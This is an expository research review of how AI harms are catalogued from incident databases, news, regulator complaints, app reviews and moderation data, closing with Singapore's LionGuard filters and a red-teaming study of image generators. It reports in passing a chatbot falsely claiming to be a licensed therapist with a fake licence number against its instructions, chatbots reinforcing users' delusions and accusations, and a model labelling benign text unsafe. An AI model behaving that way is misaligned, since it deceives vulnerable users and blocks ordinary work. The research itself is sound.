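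The AI Incident Database requires each incident to involve a specific event. Two years after its launch, its editors had a backlog of reports that described a real concern but no qualifying event, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). The current guide classifies such reports as "issues". It also excludes routine outages and ordinary inconvenience, so most of the "user frustration" that made up 45% of the harm posts on Reddit would not qualify. These exclusions are sensible for an archive meant to prevent accidents, but the rejected reports would be an easy place to look for harms that build up without any single event.

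### Two taxonomies built from incidents

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of nine types of harm and 69 sub-categories, developed using the AIAAIC repository. The types are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. The taxonomy deliberately leaves out causes, so a wrongful arrest belongs under human rights and civil liberties whether the software was biased or the police used it carelessly.

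The first draft of the taxonomy came from existing taxonomies, human rights charters, and a survey of about 50 people, most of them users of the repository. The working group then tested the draft on 39 incidents, which helped refine the taxonomy more than generate it. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members made over 1,000 annotations, examined their disagreements, and rewrote the definitions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can handle more than two annotators.

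The project aimed to serve the general public, and members of the public reviewed drafts. The working group had more than 25 volunteers who answered an open call, which made it more open than most expert panels. But 13 of the 16 listed authors work at universities, and when they published, nobody outside the group had tried to classify incidents with the taxonomy.

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University started from this taxonomy and an earlier one for generative AI. They collected all 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They left out the OECD monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader.

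For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two harms, who suffered them, and what had gone wrong. They revised the categories as they went and finished with 41 harms in 12 categories. When a report didn't make clear whether there had been harm, they assumed there had. For example, one chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the case as though that had been the wrong choice.

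Impersonation and identity theft was the most common category, with 108 incidents, followed by political manipulation with 95. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, compared with 56 for hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. Many of the malicious cases used deepfakes for scams, political smears or non-consensual pornography. The team found one harm that was missing from the earlier taxonomies and called it "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines closed their online submission pages because editors couldn't keep up with the number of AI-written stories.

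Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues conclude that much of the harm from generative AI falls on people other than the users who benefit from it, and they recommend measures such as public disclosure and AI literacy in addition to technical fixes. On Reddit, by contrast, over 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. Both findings can be accurate for their sources, since newspapers cover incidents like a deepfake of a local politician, while someone upset by a chatbot is more likely to post about it.

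The finding may not hold for AI in general either. The Carnegie Mellon team cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. The difference could come from the technology, but that analysis also used language models to classify the incidents.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database under five taxonomies, because reading hundreds of incidents by hand takes a long time. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers to test whether the models could classify incidents as consistently as people do.

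### Counting harms in 31,252 articles

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts every harm that journalists mention, rather than counting incidents. It covers English-language outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

They searched GDELT, a database of world news, for 40 AI-related keywords between January 2022 and October 2024, and got 921,057 links. They kept only the links to a curated list of news outlets, which excluded sites such as press release distributors and left 178,172. Their software could download the text of only 31,252 of these, or 17.5%. The other articles had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages, so the sample leans towards news that anyone can read for free.

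GPT-4o then picked out 20,935 articles that described some effect of AI, good or bad. Its F1 score was 0.82 on 300 articles that the researchers had labelled themselves. The model may have been a little too strict, since it found an effect in 67% of the full set, while people found one in 77% of their random sample. Next, the model summarised every negative effect, which produced 36,793 "negative impacts" from 12,385 articles. The researchers compared the summaries of 50 articles with the originals and were satisfied with 48.

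Finally, GPT-4o sorted each impact into one of the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy, or "other". Its average F1 score was 0.90 on 300 impacts that the researchers had labeled by hand. Scores ranged from 1.00 for AI system safety to 0.76 for human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance and emotional dependence. Because the 300 labels are spread over seven domains, the scores for the rarer ones are based on few examples.

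The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each kind of harm. An article can mention several.

| Domain (shortened) | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
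| AI system safety and failures | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm was by far the most common category in South African news coverage, while malicious use was the most common in Britain, India, Australia and Israel. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's result may reflect the importance of social justice there, and that the histories of South Africa and Israel may explain why outlets in both countries wrote more about discrimination. They say they lack the local expertise to be sure.

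The differences between countries could also be explained by which news outlets were sampled. The South African sample comes from three outlets, and one of them, the *Daily Maverick*, supplied 148 of the 206 articles. The *Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of Israel's 266. The researchers found that the differences were unlikely to be due to chance in every domain except privacy, but their tests treat each article as independent. Articles from one newsroom share editors and reporters, so one paper's editorial choices can look like a national difference. The Indian sample comes from four outlets and excludes everything published in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. The results for the United States and Britain, with 69 and 18 outlets, are much more reliable.

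*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a sister study by the same three researchers, covered 27 countries and drew its harm categories from news articles. The researchers collected 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles and first clustered them with software, but each cluster mixed different types of harm. They then labelled the impacts by type instead, which gave six categories. Societal risks got the most attention, followed by legal and rights-related, content safety, cognitive, existential and environmental risks.

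Environmental risk came last here, whereas in the six-country study it is part of the largest domain. The two results are compatible because the MIT taxonomy puts data centres' energy use in the same domain as job losses and inequality. Someone who saw only the table above could easily conclude, mistakenly, that newspapers write a lot about AI's effect on the environment.

### The same category for opposite complaints

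Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets' coverage by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36% of their articles, and left-leaning outlets in 25%. Based on these figures alone, the American right seems more worried about AI discrimination than the left.

Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets reported on different subjects. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour, and an eight-months-pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software matched her to a carjacking suspect. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives, and that moderation software flagged insults to women more readily than insults to men.

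Malicious use appeared in 43% of right-leaning articles and 36% of left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets warned that AI would "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning ones warned that it would promote a far-right one. Both sides covered misinformation almost equally, in about 21% of articles. Left-leaning outlets had their largest lead on socioeconomic and environmental harm, which they mentioned in 37% of articles, compared with 26% for right-leaning outlets. Outlets just right of centre mentioned it most, at 40%, so coverage did not decline steadily from left to right.

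The sample of right-leaning articles is small, at around 460, and three sites supplied about three-quarters of them. One of the three, NewsBusters, supplied 116. It exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, so it was likely to find bias in chatbots too. The figures therefore describe a few partisan websites better than conservative opinion in general.

A developer who learns that coverage of discrimination has doubled still doesn't know whether to make an image generator show more people of colour or fewer. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because complaints about showing too few and complaints about showing too many both fit the category's definition. Splitting the category by who is said to have been harmed would at least reveal the disagreement. Establishing which complaints describe real harms would take separate work, and political factions have a strong interest in the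 answer.

### What makes the news

Journalists like dramatic stories, and incident databases built from news reports reflect this. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July lists 11 incidents involving chatbots and risks such as self-harm or violence. At least eight of them concern suicide or attacks on other people. These terrible events belong in the archive, but for every user involved in one, many others may sleep badly, withdraw from friends or follow poor advice, and reporters will not hear about most of these cases.

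Newspapers usually report slow harms as trends, so these harms rarely appear in incident databases. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 36% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues analysed. Among the 499 incidents in the Carnegie Mellon study, job loss came up once and environmental harm twice. Both studies draw heavily on journalism, so much of the difference probably comes from incident databases' rule that each entry must describe an event.

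Other harms stay out of the news because the people who know about them keep quiet. As Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out, companies have little reason to publicise faults they find while building and testing a product, and people who use AI against the rules at work or college have good reason to hide it.

Coverage also depends on where editors look. After seeing reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for older cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 political incidents added in those three months involve Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Atherton's previous roundup, for February to April, includes fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria, dating back to 2024, that the database had missed at the time. Such searches are a good way to reduce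 the bias towards English-language news, but they make the database's numbers even less suitable for ranking harms.

Novelty also affects news coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some account for a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A theme's share can decline because the harm has become rarer, because newsrooms have lost interest in it, or because there is more news about other themes.

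Human-computer interaction got the least coverage of the seven domains in all six countries, at 9% of articles overall. Part of this may be classification error, since GPT-4o was least accurate on this domain. The sample also ends in October 2024, so it misses many later reports and lawsuits about chatbots and suicide. But news reports probably also miss many of these harms because someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot has no specific event to take to a newspaper, though they can easily post about it on Reddit. In the Carnegie Mellon study, overreliance and addiction were each recorded in just one of the 499 incidents.

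Grief over lost AI companions, the subject of 8,477 Reddit posts, appears in one of the 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026. The entry describes a ChatGPT user who spent more than 20 hours a week with an "AI boyfriend" and grieved each time the chatbot reached the limit of what it could remember. The entry's title mentions the user's emotional dependence before the grief.

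## Complaints to regulators and reviews of AI apps

People can complain to a regulator about problems that newspapers would never cover. A complaint normally names a product, alleges an injury and asks for a remedy, while a forum post may do none of these. FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) is a set of complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. One concerns OpenAI's removal of older models such as GPT-4o from its $20-a-month plan in August 2025. A subscriber who used them for research asked the company to restore them for at least 12 months or to sell access as an affordable add-on.

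Another person who complained to the FTC about losing GPT-4o said they shook uncontrollably, couldn't eat, and needed their psychiatrist to adjust their medication. When a complaint states an injury and a remedy, it is easier to tell whether the user was grieving or missed a useful tool. The Reddit counts couldn't distinguish between the two.

The regulator's powers also influence what people write. The FTC acts against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and a third user described the removal of the same models as a deceptive "bait-and-switch". The user may have chosen that wording more to fit what the FTC can punish than to describe what upset them.

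### From injury to record

Few injuries lead to a complaint, because the injured person has to notice the harm, attribute it to an AI product, know where to complain, and bother to do it. Some people drop out at each step.

Suppose that a chatbot company overcharges 1,000 customers, and that biased hiring software unfairly rejects 10,000 applicants. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Step | Overcharged customers | Rejected applicants |
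|---|---|---|
| Suffer the harm | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Notice it | 95%, leaving 950 | 10%, leaving 1,000 |
| Attribute it to the AI product | 95%, leaving 903 | 20%, leaving 200 |
| Know where to complain | 30%, leaving 271 | 30%, leaving 60 |
| Bother to complain | 20%, leaving 54 | 20%, leaving 12 |

The hiring software harms ten times as many people but produces less than a quarter as many complaints. The last two steps are the same for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from how easy each harm is to notice and trace. Multiplying all complaint counts by the same factor would not correct for it.

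Reporting rates are hard to estimate even for fraud, whose victims usually discover the loss. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, reports that people aged 60 and over told the FTC they lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025. The FTC estimates that they actually lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, so reports covered between 2.5% and 22% of the losses.

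Delusions are especially likely to go unreported, because the person who has them is unlikely to recognize them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) addresses this by also accepting reports from relatives, partners and friends. Its online survey collected 185 accounts of mental harm linked to chatbots, and pairs of raters with clinical experience coded them for delusional beliefs. Many accounts described heavy use and a chatbot that seemed to confirm the beliefs. The respondents chose to take part, so the study can't show how common such cases are.

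### What people tell the FTC about chatbots

The FTC keeps complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database for law enforcement. According to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, the database held about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Gizmodo's *This was trauma by simulation* describes a separate records request that produced 93 complaints about ChatGPT from one year. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. The two sets may overlap, so adding them could count some complaints twice.

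Many complaints are about ordinary consumer problems, such as usage limits on plans customers believed were unlimited, subscriptions they couldn't cancel, repeated charges, and support staff who never replied. Others are more serious. A customer in Taiwan wrote that following ChatGPT's instructions had wiped their storage drives, which held evidence for a lawsuit. Another person accused xAI's chatbot, Grok, of spreading a blood libel against Jews.

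FedScoop did not verify any of these claims. The FTC doesn't respond to each complaint, but it uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to warn the public about trends in fraud. In September 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC has not said what conduct it is examining, so it is unclear whether the complaints contributed to the investigation.

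Some complaints name the wrong company. A few people who complained about xAI had confused it with cryptocurrency services. Another person lost thousands to a fake hotel-reviewing job on a website with "openai" in its address. A keyword search would count this as a complaint against OpenAI, although the scammers had apparently only used its name.

Other people cite the chatbot's own words as proof. One person wrote that three versions of ChatGPT had "independently confirmed" that OpenAI stole their ideas. Another cited ChatGPT's "admission" that it had ignored their privacy settings. Chatbots are not a reliable source on how their developers handle data, and they may agree with an accusation simply because the user keeps making it. These complaints are weak evidence of theft or a privacy breach, but they suggest that chatbots can reinforce a user's suspicions. Software that sorts complaints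 by what they allege would record the alleged theft or breach but miss the chatbot's effect on the user.

Organisations can submit stronger evidence because they can run tests. 404 Media reported that the Consumer Federation of America built a chatbot on Meta's platform and instructed it not to claim to be a licensed therapist. The chatbot claimed to be licensed anyway and gave a fake licence number. The FTC could repeat that test, but it would struggle to reconstruct what happened to the drives in Taiwan.

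### Where people can complain

No single regulator takes every complaint about AI, so people have to work out which law applies to their problem. In the United States, the FTC takes general consumer complaints and has a separate website for reporting intimate images shared without consent. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that victims first ask the platform to remove the image and can report the platform if the image is still up 48 hours later. The law covers AI-generated fakes as well as real photographs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles complaints about lenders, debt collectors and credit reports, whether or not software made the decision. European data protection authorities handle complaints about personal data.

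Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. This right applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. The complainant doesn't need to be the victim, so a charity could complain on behalf of job applicants who never learned that software had rejected them. But the complaint must concern a breach of the Act. Some duties take effect later, and withdrawing an AI companion probably doesn't breach any of the Act's duties. Article 85 also only requires the authority to take complaints into account, and doesn't promise the complainant a remedy.

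Researchers can learn about new harms from complaints only if they can read the complaints. For over a decade, the CFPB published people's own accounts of their problems if they agreed. Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives* counts 3.84 million such narratives among 17.2 million complaints, or about 22%. In August 2026, the bureau announced that it would stop publishing them. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, quotes its explanation that they are "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". Researchers therefore have good reason not to rank harms by number of complaints, but this is a poor reason to withhold the narratives, because even an unrepresentative, one-sided account can reveal a harm that nobody had listed.

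Complaint counts can also change for reasons that have little to do with harm. Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed the increase on abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. In February 2026, the CFPB added three pages that people must click through before complaining. Consumer advocates expect this to reduce submissions, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026).

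### What app reviews reveal and what they bury

Reviewing an app takes less effort than writing to a regulator, and the user doesn't need to know which law applies. Researchers can therefore collect millions of reviews. But reviewers are generally people who installed the app, so their reviews contain little about harm to anyone else, such as the target of a deepfake.

*What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) collected 54,748 reviews of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity from Google's and Apple's app stores. Removing duplicates, very short reviews and non-English reviews left 17,012. One model grouped these by topic, and a second judged whether each was positive or negative. It judged 91% of reviews about advertising to be negative, the highest share for any topic, followed by logging in (89%), server reliability (83%) and subscription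 prices (73%). These percentages don't measure how many people each problem affected or how badly.

The software was also less reliable at identifying concerns about privacy and trust. When the researchers checked its topics by hand on a sample of 300 reviews, agreement on such abstract themes was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.24). Someone who can't log in will probably mention "login" or "account", but people can express a worry about privacy in many ways without using the word. Privacy harms are therefore easy to miss, both because there are so many reviews about bills and crashes and because the software fails to recognise them. Some still appeared in the results, including concerns about DeepSeek's Chinese origin and what it meant for users' data.

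Removing billing complaints before building categories can keep them from obscuring other harms. *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) started with 18.63 million reviews of about 11,000 apps and used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to keep only those about privacy or security, which left 601,257. The model then extracted the phrases that described each concern.

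The team's method, TaxoScale, builds on an existing expert taxonomy with 20 broad categories. Software converts phrases and category names into numbers and compares them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Each phrase joins its closest category if the similarity is at least 0.5; otherwise it goes into a separate pool. The software then clusters the phrases in each category and in the pool into smaller groups, and another language model names the groups.

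The pool is useful because it lets concerns that fit no existing category form a new one. The resulting taxonomy has two branches that earlier ones lacked, on network security and parental controls. However, only 2.88 million of the original reviews were of AI-related apps, so these concerns are about mobile apps in general.

The filter had an F1 score of 0.97 on 300 labelled reviews, but a test that small can't rule out the kind of false positives that can also distort rare categories on Reddit. If the filter wrongly kept 1% of the roughly 18 million irrelevant reviews, they would make up about 180,000 of the 601,257 reviews it kept.

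App reviews can reveal emotional harms as well as technical problems such as crashes. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025) used language models to find the main topics in 1,035,342 Google Play reviews of 171 apps. The best version of the method was 91% accurate when checked by hand. "Emotional connection" was among the top ten topics, with early reviews mostly about novelty and later ones raising dependency and addiction. Reviews about content rules shifted from trust and privacy towards censorship and bias. Individual reviews can be very specific, such as one complaining that a photo app had repeatedly shown a dark-skinned friend as white.

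AlMulla and colleagues also compared the topics with those in Apple's store to see whether their findings applied beyond Google Play. A ranking from one store may partly reflect who owns the phones that use it.

Star ratings can hide dependency, since someone who relies heavily on a companion app may give it five stars. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Playing Games with My Heart*, a study of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They first used the apps themselves and recorded "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Then they searched 13,984 reviews for the same behaviours. They searched only reviews with one to three stars for dark patterns, but searched all of them for human-like design because some users enjoy it.

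For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a sample review describing it, retrieved the 20 most similar real reviews, and counted how many were relevant. The counts can't show how common a complaint is, because each is capped at 20. The researchers had already seen each behaviour themselves, so they didn't have to rely on reviewers to notice it, but the method is less suited to finding harms they hadn't thought to look for.

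### When AI writes the complaint

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by August 2024, language models had written or substantially modified about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The estimate, based on 687,241 complaints, rose from 1.5% before ChatGPT, when any detections were false positives, to 15.3% in August 2023, then levelled off. Liang and colleagues note that the apparent plateau could mean that AI writing had become harder to detect. The data are now over two years old.

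Their method estimates α, the share of complaints written by AI, without deciding who wrote each one. If P is the pattern of word use in human complaints and Q the pattern in AI-written ones, a mixed collection should follow the pattern (1 − α)P + αQ. The researchers find the α that makes the observed words most likely.

AI use was higher in highly urbanised areas than elsewhere (18.2% against 10.9%). It was also slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9% against 17.4%), so chatbots may be helping people who would otherwise find it hard to write a complaint. That would make the complaints more representative, although AI use also makes their wording less reliable as evidence of what people think.

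Mining methods often depend on wording. Rowe and colleagues, for instance, used a model to estimate how severe each author thought the harm was. If a chatbot wrote the text, its tone may reflect the chatbot's usual style more than the person's distress. Two genuine complaints may also be phrased alike only because both people used the same chatbot, which makes fabricated mass comments harder to spot.

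The harm categories in a complaint may come from a chatbot. One FTC complaint about ChatGPT has a section headed "Consumer Harm" that lists "wasted time", "false trust impression" and "hidden terms". It's unclear from the text whether a person or a chatbot came up with that list. If a chatbot did, researchers who extract "false trust impression" from the complaint would mistake a language model's category of harm for a consumer's.

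Researchers can test how much their results depend on writing style. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines whether AI decisions about bank complaints change when the wording changes but the facts stay the same. As a control, it also changes the facts while keeping the style, for example by multiplying every dollar amount by ten. Anyone mining complaints could run the same test on harm labels and severity scores, which should change with the facts but not with the wording.

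Removing AI-written complaints would be a worse solution. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact*, tested seven AI detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged more than half as AI-written. They flagged far fewer after Liang had ChatGPT make the essays sound more like a native speaker's. Using such detectors could therefore discard complaints that immigrants wrote themselves.

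Standard forms may reduce AI drafting in complaints. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints by people who represent themselves in US federal courts. After generative AI became available, the share with strong signs of AI drafting rose by a net 13.9% among free-form complaints but only 4.3% among those on standard forms. A form that asks separately for the product, date, loss and desired remedy also gives researchers facts that depend less on writing style, though people may use a chatbot to fill it in.

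Complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission have surged as people use AI to write them, and the commission now asks for "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission*). *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) identifies 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other credible sources linked a strain on public services to AI use. Ten involved complaints to regulators. The study doesn't establish that AI caused the surges, but it warns that the quickest remedies, such as fees, often make services less accessible. A fee would deter people with little money, however serious their complaint.

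## Turning a community's categories into filters, tests and training data

Singapore's government screens some of its AI systems with LionGuard, a filter that checks what people type and what the systems answer. Most of its training examples come from local web forums, so it shows how a community's words can be used to build a working product, and who makes the decisions in that process.

### From forum to filter in Singapore

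Many Singaporeans write online in Singlish, a creole that mixes English with Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese. Filters designed for standard English miss many of its insults. "Ceca", for example, is the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, but it has become a slur for Indians. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) of GovTech, the government's technology agency, built a filter to catch such language.

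Foo and Khoo collected about 8.9 million comments from 2020 to 2023. These came from three Singaporean subreddits and a board on HardwareZone, a forum with a reputation for misogyny and xenophobia. Even so, few of the comments were harmful, partly because moderators had often deleted the worst ones. To find enough examples, they picked out whole threads that discussed controversial topics or contained words from a list. The list includes many slurs and swear words, but also "indian", "foreign" and "presidential election". This gave them about 400,000 texts, from which they drew 69,000 at random. They added another 69,000 from the rest of the collection, for a total of 138,000.

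The filter has seven harm categories: hateful, harassment, encouraging public harm, encouraging self-harm, sexual, toxic and violent. Foo and Khoo derived them, without input from HardwareZone users, from the categories in filters by OpenAI, Meta and Google's Jigsaw unit, and took account of two Singaporean codes of practice for online content.

Three language models then labelled the comments. Their instructions included a glossary of Singlish slang and worked examples, and required a reason for each label. A fourth model, Llama 2, failed the trial because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. It interpreted a comment about po chai pills, a herbal stomach remedy, as a possible reference to sexual enhancement drugs. Foo and Khoo trained the main safe-or-unsafe filter only on the 99,597 texts on which all three models agreed.

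The filter uses one model to convert each comment into numbers and a basic regression to turn those into a score. Foo and Khoo compared filters by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of strictness and is 1 for a perfect filter. LionGuard scored 0.82, OpenAI's filter 0.68, Jigsaw's 0.59 and Meta's 0.46. At the usual cutoff, LionGuard caught 81% of the unsafe comments and OpenAI's filter caught 56%. But 37% of the comments LionGuard flagged were safe, compared with 26% for OpenAI's filter.

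This comparison favours LionGuard because the labels treated as correct came from the same three models that had labelled its training data, and its rivals hadn't been trained on those models' labels. Some categories also had very few examples. Only 82 texts were labelled as encouraging self-harm, so the test set probably contained about a dozen of them.

Foo and Khoo compared the models' labels with human ones. They hired 95 Singapore residents and had three people judge each of 11,997 texts. All three agreed on whether a text was safe only 53% of the time. On the 3,332 texts (28% of the sample) where the three people agreed with one another and the three models did too, the human and model labels matched 94% of the time. This gives little evidence of how well the labels match on the other 72%, which include the texts people disagree about.

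Foo and Khoo see the disagreement as a reason to prefer language models, which label more consistently. But the annotators' disagreement may reflect a real one among Singaporeans about what is harmful, in which case consistent labels hide it. About three of the 95 annotators were Indian, so almost none belonged to the group that "ceca" insults.

### What LionGuard 2 changed

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, rebuilt the filter with a much smaller training set of 26,207 texts, including 20,333 local comments. People don't talk to chatbots the way they argue on forums, so the team also had a language model rewrite comments as chatbot requests and kept 2,098 of the results. The rest came from public English datasets. To choose the labelling models, the team compared six models with six people and picked the three whose labels best matched the people's.

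The new version has six categories, some with two levels of severity. For instance, a discriminatory remark is level one and hate speech is level two. The new version also covers Chinese, Malay and, to some extent, Tamil.

Tan and colleagues provide the best evidence that the community's own words matter. When they trained the filter only on local comments, its average F1 score was 80.3%. Training it only on public English datasets gave 45.3%, and adding those datasets to the local comments raised the score only to 81.5%.

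LionGuard 2 remains weak in Tamil. On RabakBench, a local benchmark that uses the same taxonomy, it scored 88% in Singlish, far ahead of every rival. In Tamil it scored 67%, behind Google's filter at 73% and slightly behind the older LionGuard. The team tried adding machine-translated Tamil comments, but these made LionGuard 2 worse. They suspect that the translations lost the insult or got the context wrong.

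In both versions, the community supplied the language and most of the examples, while officials and engineers supplied the categories. Tan and colleagues describe their categories as customised to their organisation's needs. In the Reddit study by Rowe and colleagues, people described harms that had happened to them, whereas the harm on HardwareZone was the comments themselves, and the people who wrote them weren't complaining about it.

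### Learning norms from deleted comments

Researchers can use moderators' decisions to collect judgements from a community as well as examples. Each deletion is evidence of what a moderator would not accept, including things the written rules don't cover.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) looked for these unwritten rules in comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected for a 2018 study of Reddit's norms. The earlier team logged comments as they appeared between May 2016 and March 2017, checked a day later which ones moderators had removed, and recovered the text from the logs. This gave them about 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits, in which they found some norms shared by many communities and others specific to a few. Park and colleagues (2021) instead used moderators' notes explaining which rule a comment broke. Those notes are more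 informative, but only a few communities provide them.

Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each subreddit on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. The model splits a comment at random into a phrase, t₁, and the remaining text, t₂. It scores each part without seeing the other, then adds the scores:

P(removed) = softmax(s(t₁) + s(t₂))

Here s gives one score for removal and one for survival, and softmax converts the totals into probabilities. Because the model never processes the whole comment at once, it must learn how much a phrase counts on its own. The researchers then had every subreddit's model score the same list of phrases to compare communities. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, where users accused each other of being Russian spies, but averaged 0.56 across subreddits.

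Official rules were a poor guide to what moderators remove. ChatGPT predicted removals with an F1 score of 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when given the official rules. A model trained on each subreddit's past removals reached 0.81. Meta's LlamaGuard 2, a filter for chatbots, scored 0.18, which suggests that the categories AI companies use cover little of what Reddit's moderators delete.

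A removal shows that a moderator deleted a comment, but not why or whether other members agreed. In r/Games, moderators often removed criticism of game companies. Kim and colleagues suppose that the moderators thought these comments added nothing, but a moderator who was a fan of the companies would have deleted the same ones. Members who hated the moderators' decisions may also have left.

Moderators have an obvious interest in comments that criticise moderators. In 16% of the subreddits, they had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that mentioned "mod". The true rate is probably lower, because removed comments make up half of the data but only about 5% of comments on Reddit. A 90% rate in such a balanced sample corresponds to a rate on Reddit itself of (9 × 0.05) / (9 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 32%, which is still six times the average. A filter trained on these decisions would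 learn to protect moderators from criticism. The researchers had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned "mod" without criticising anyone, and 16 of the 60 models they tested would have deleted all 50.

Moderators also remove posts based on what people may say to each other, which can have little to do with AI. Moderators of r/fantasyfootball remove many questions about users' own teams, probably because the rules ban separate threads for such questions. They presumably don't mind if a chatbot answers them.

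### Asking people what the form left out

Researchers can also ask local people directly what they consider harmful. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had more than 500 students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail. Each student typed a request, saw 12 pictures from several image generators, picked out any harmful ones and answered questions about them. The form listed four types of harm (sexually explicit, violent, stereotyping and hateful) and had an "Other" option with space to explain.

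The students submitted 26,139 harmful images, about 15% of them with a written explanation. A language model grouped the explanations from each place into 60 clusters. Two researchers then read the clusters' contents, ignoring the model's names for them, and worked out the types of harm themselves. They left out Nigeria, where only 0.3% of submissions had an explanation.

| Type of harm | Examples that students reported |
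|---|---|
| Violating religious norms | A Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple; people wearing sandals in a temple |
| Ignoring local laws and customs | Peacocks as pets in India; a child shaking an elder's hand instead of touching their feet |
| Omens and taboos | A monitor lizard inside an Indian house; Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday in Ghana |
| Erasure of a culture | The goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of a veena; a white man operating on a sheep, when the student had asked for a surgeon from the Ewe people |

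Researchers had already studied erasure, but the other three don't clearly fit any of the form's four types. Google's image filter, ShieldGemma 2, rated 55.5% of all submitted images as safe.

Filters also missed some requests written in local language. A request for a man serving raw pork in a "mosque" counted as unsafe, but the same request with "masjid" got through. ShieldGemma's text filter let through about 39% of the requests it blocked in English when they were in the students' original mix of languages.

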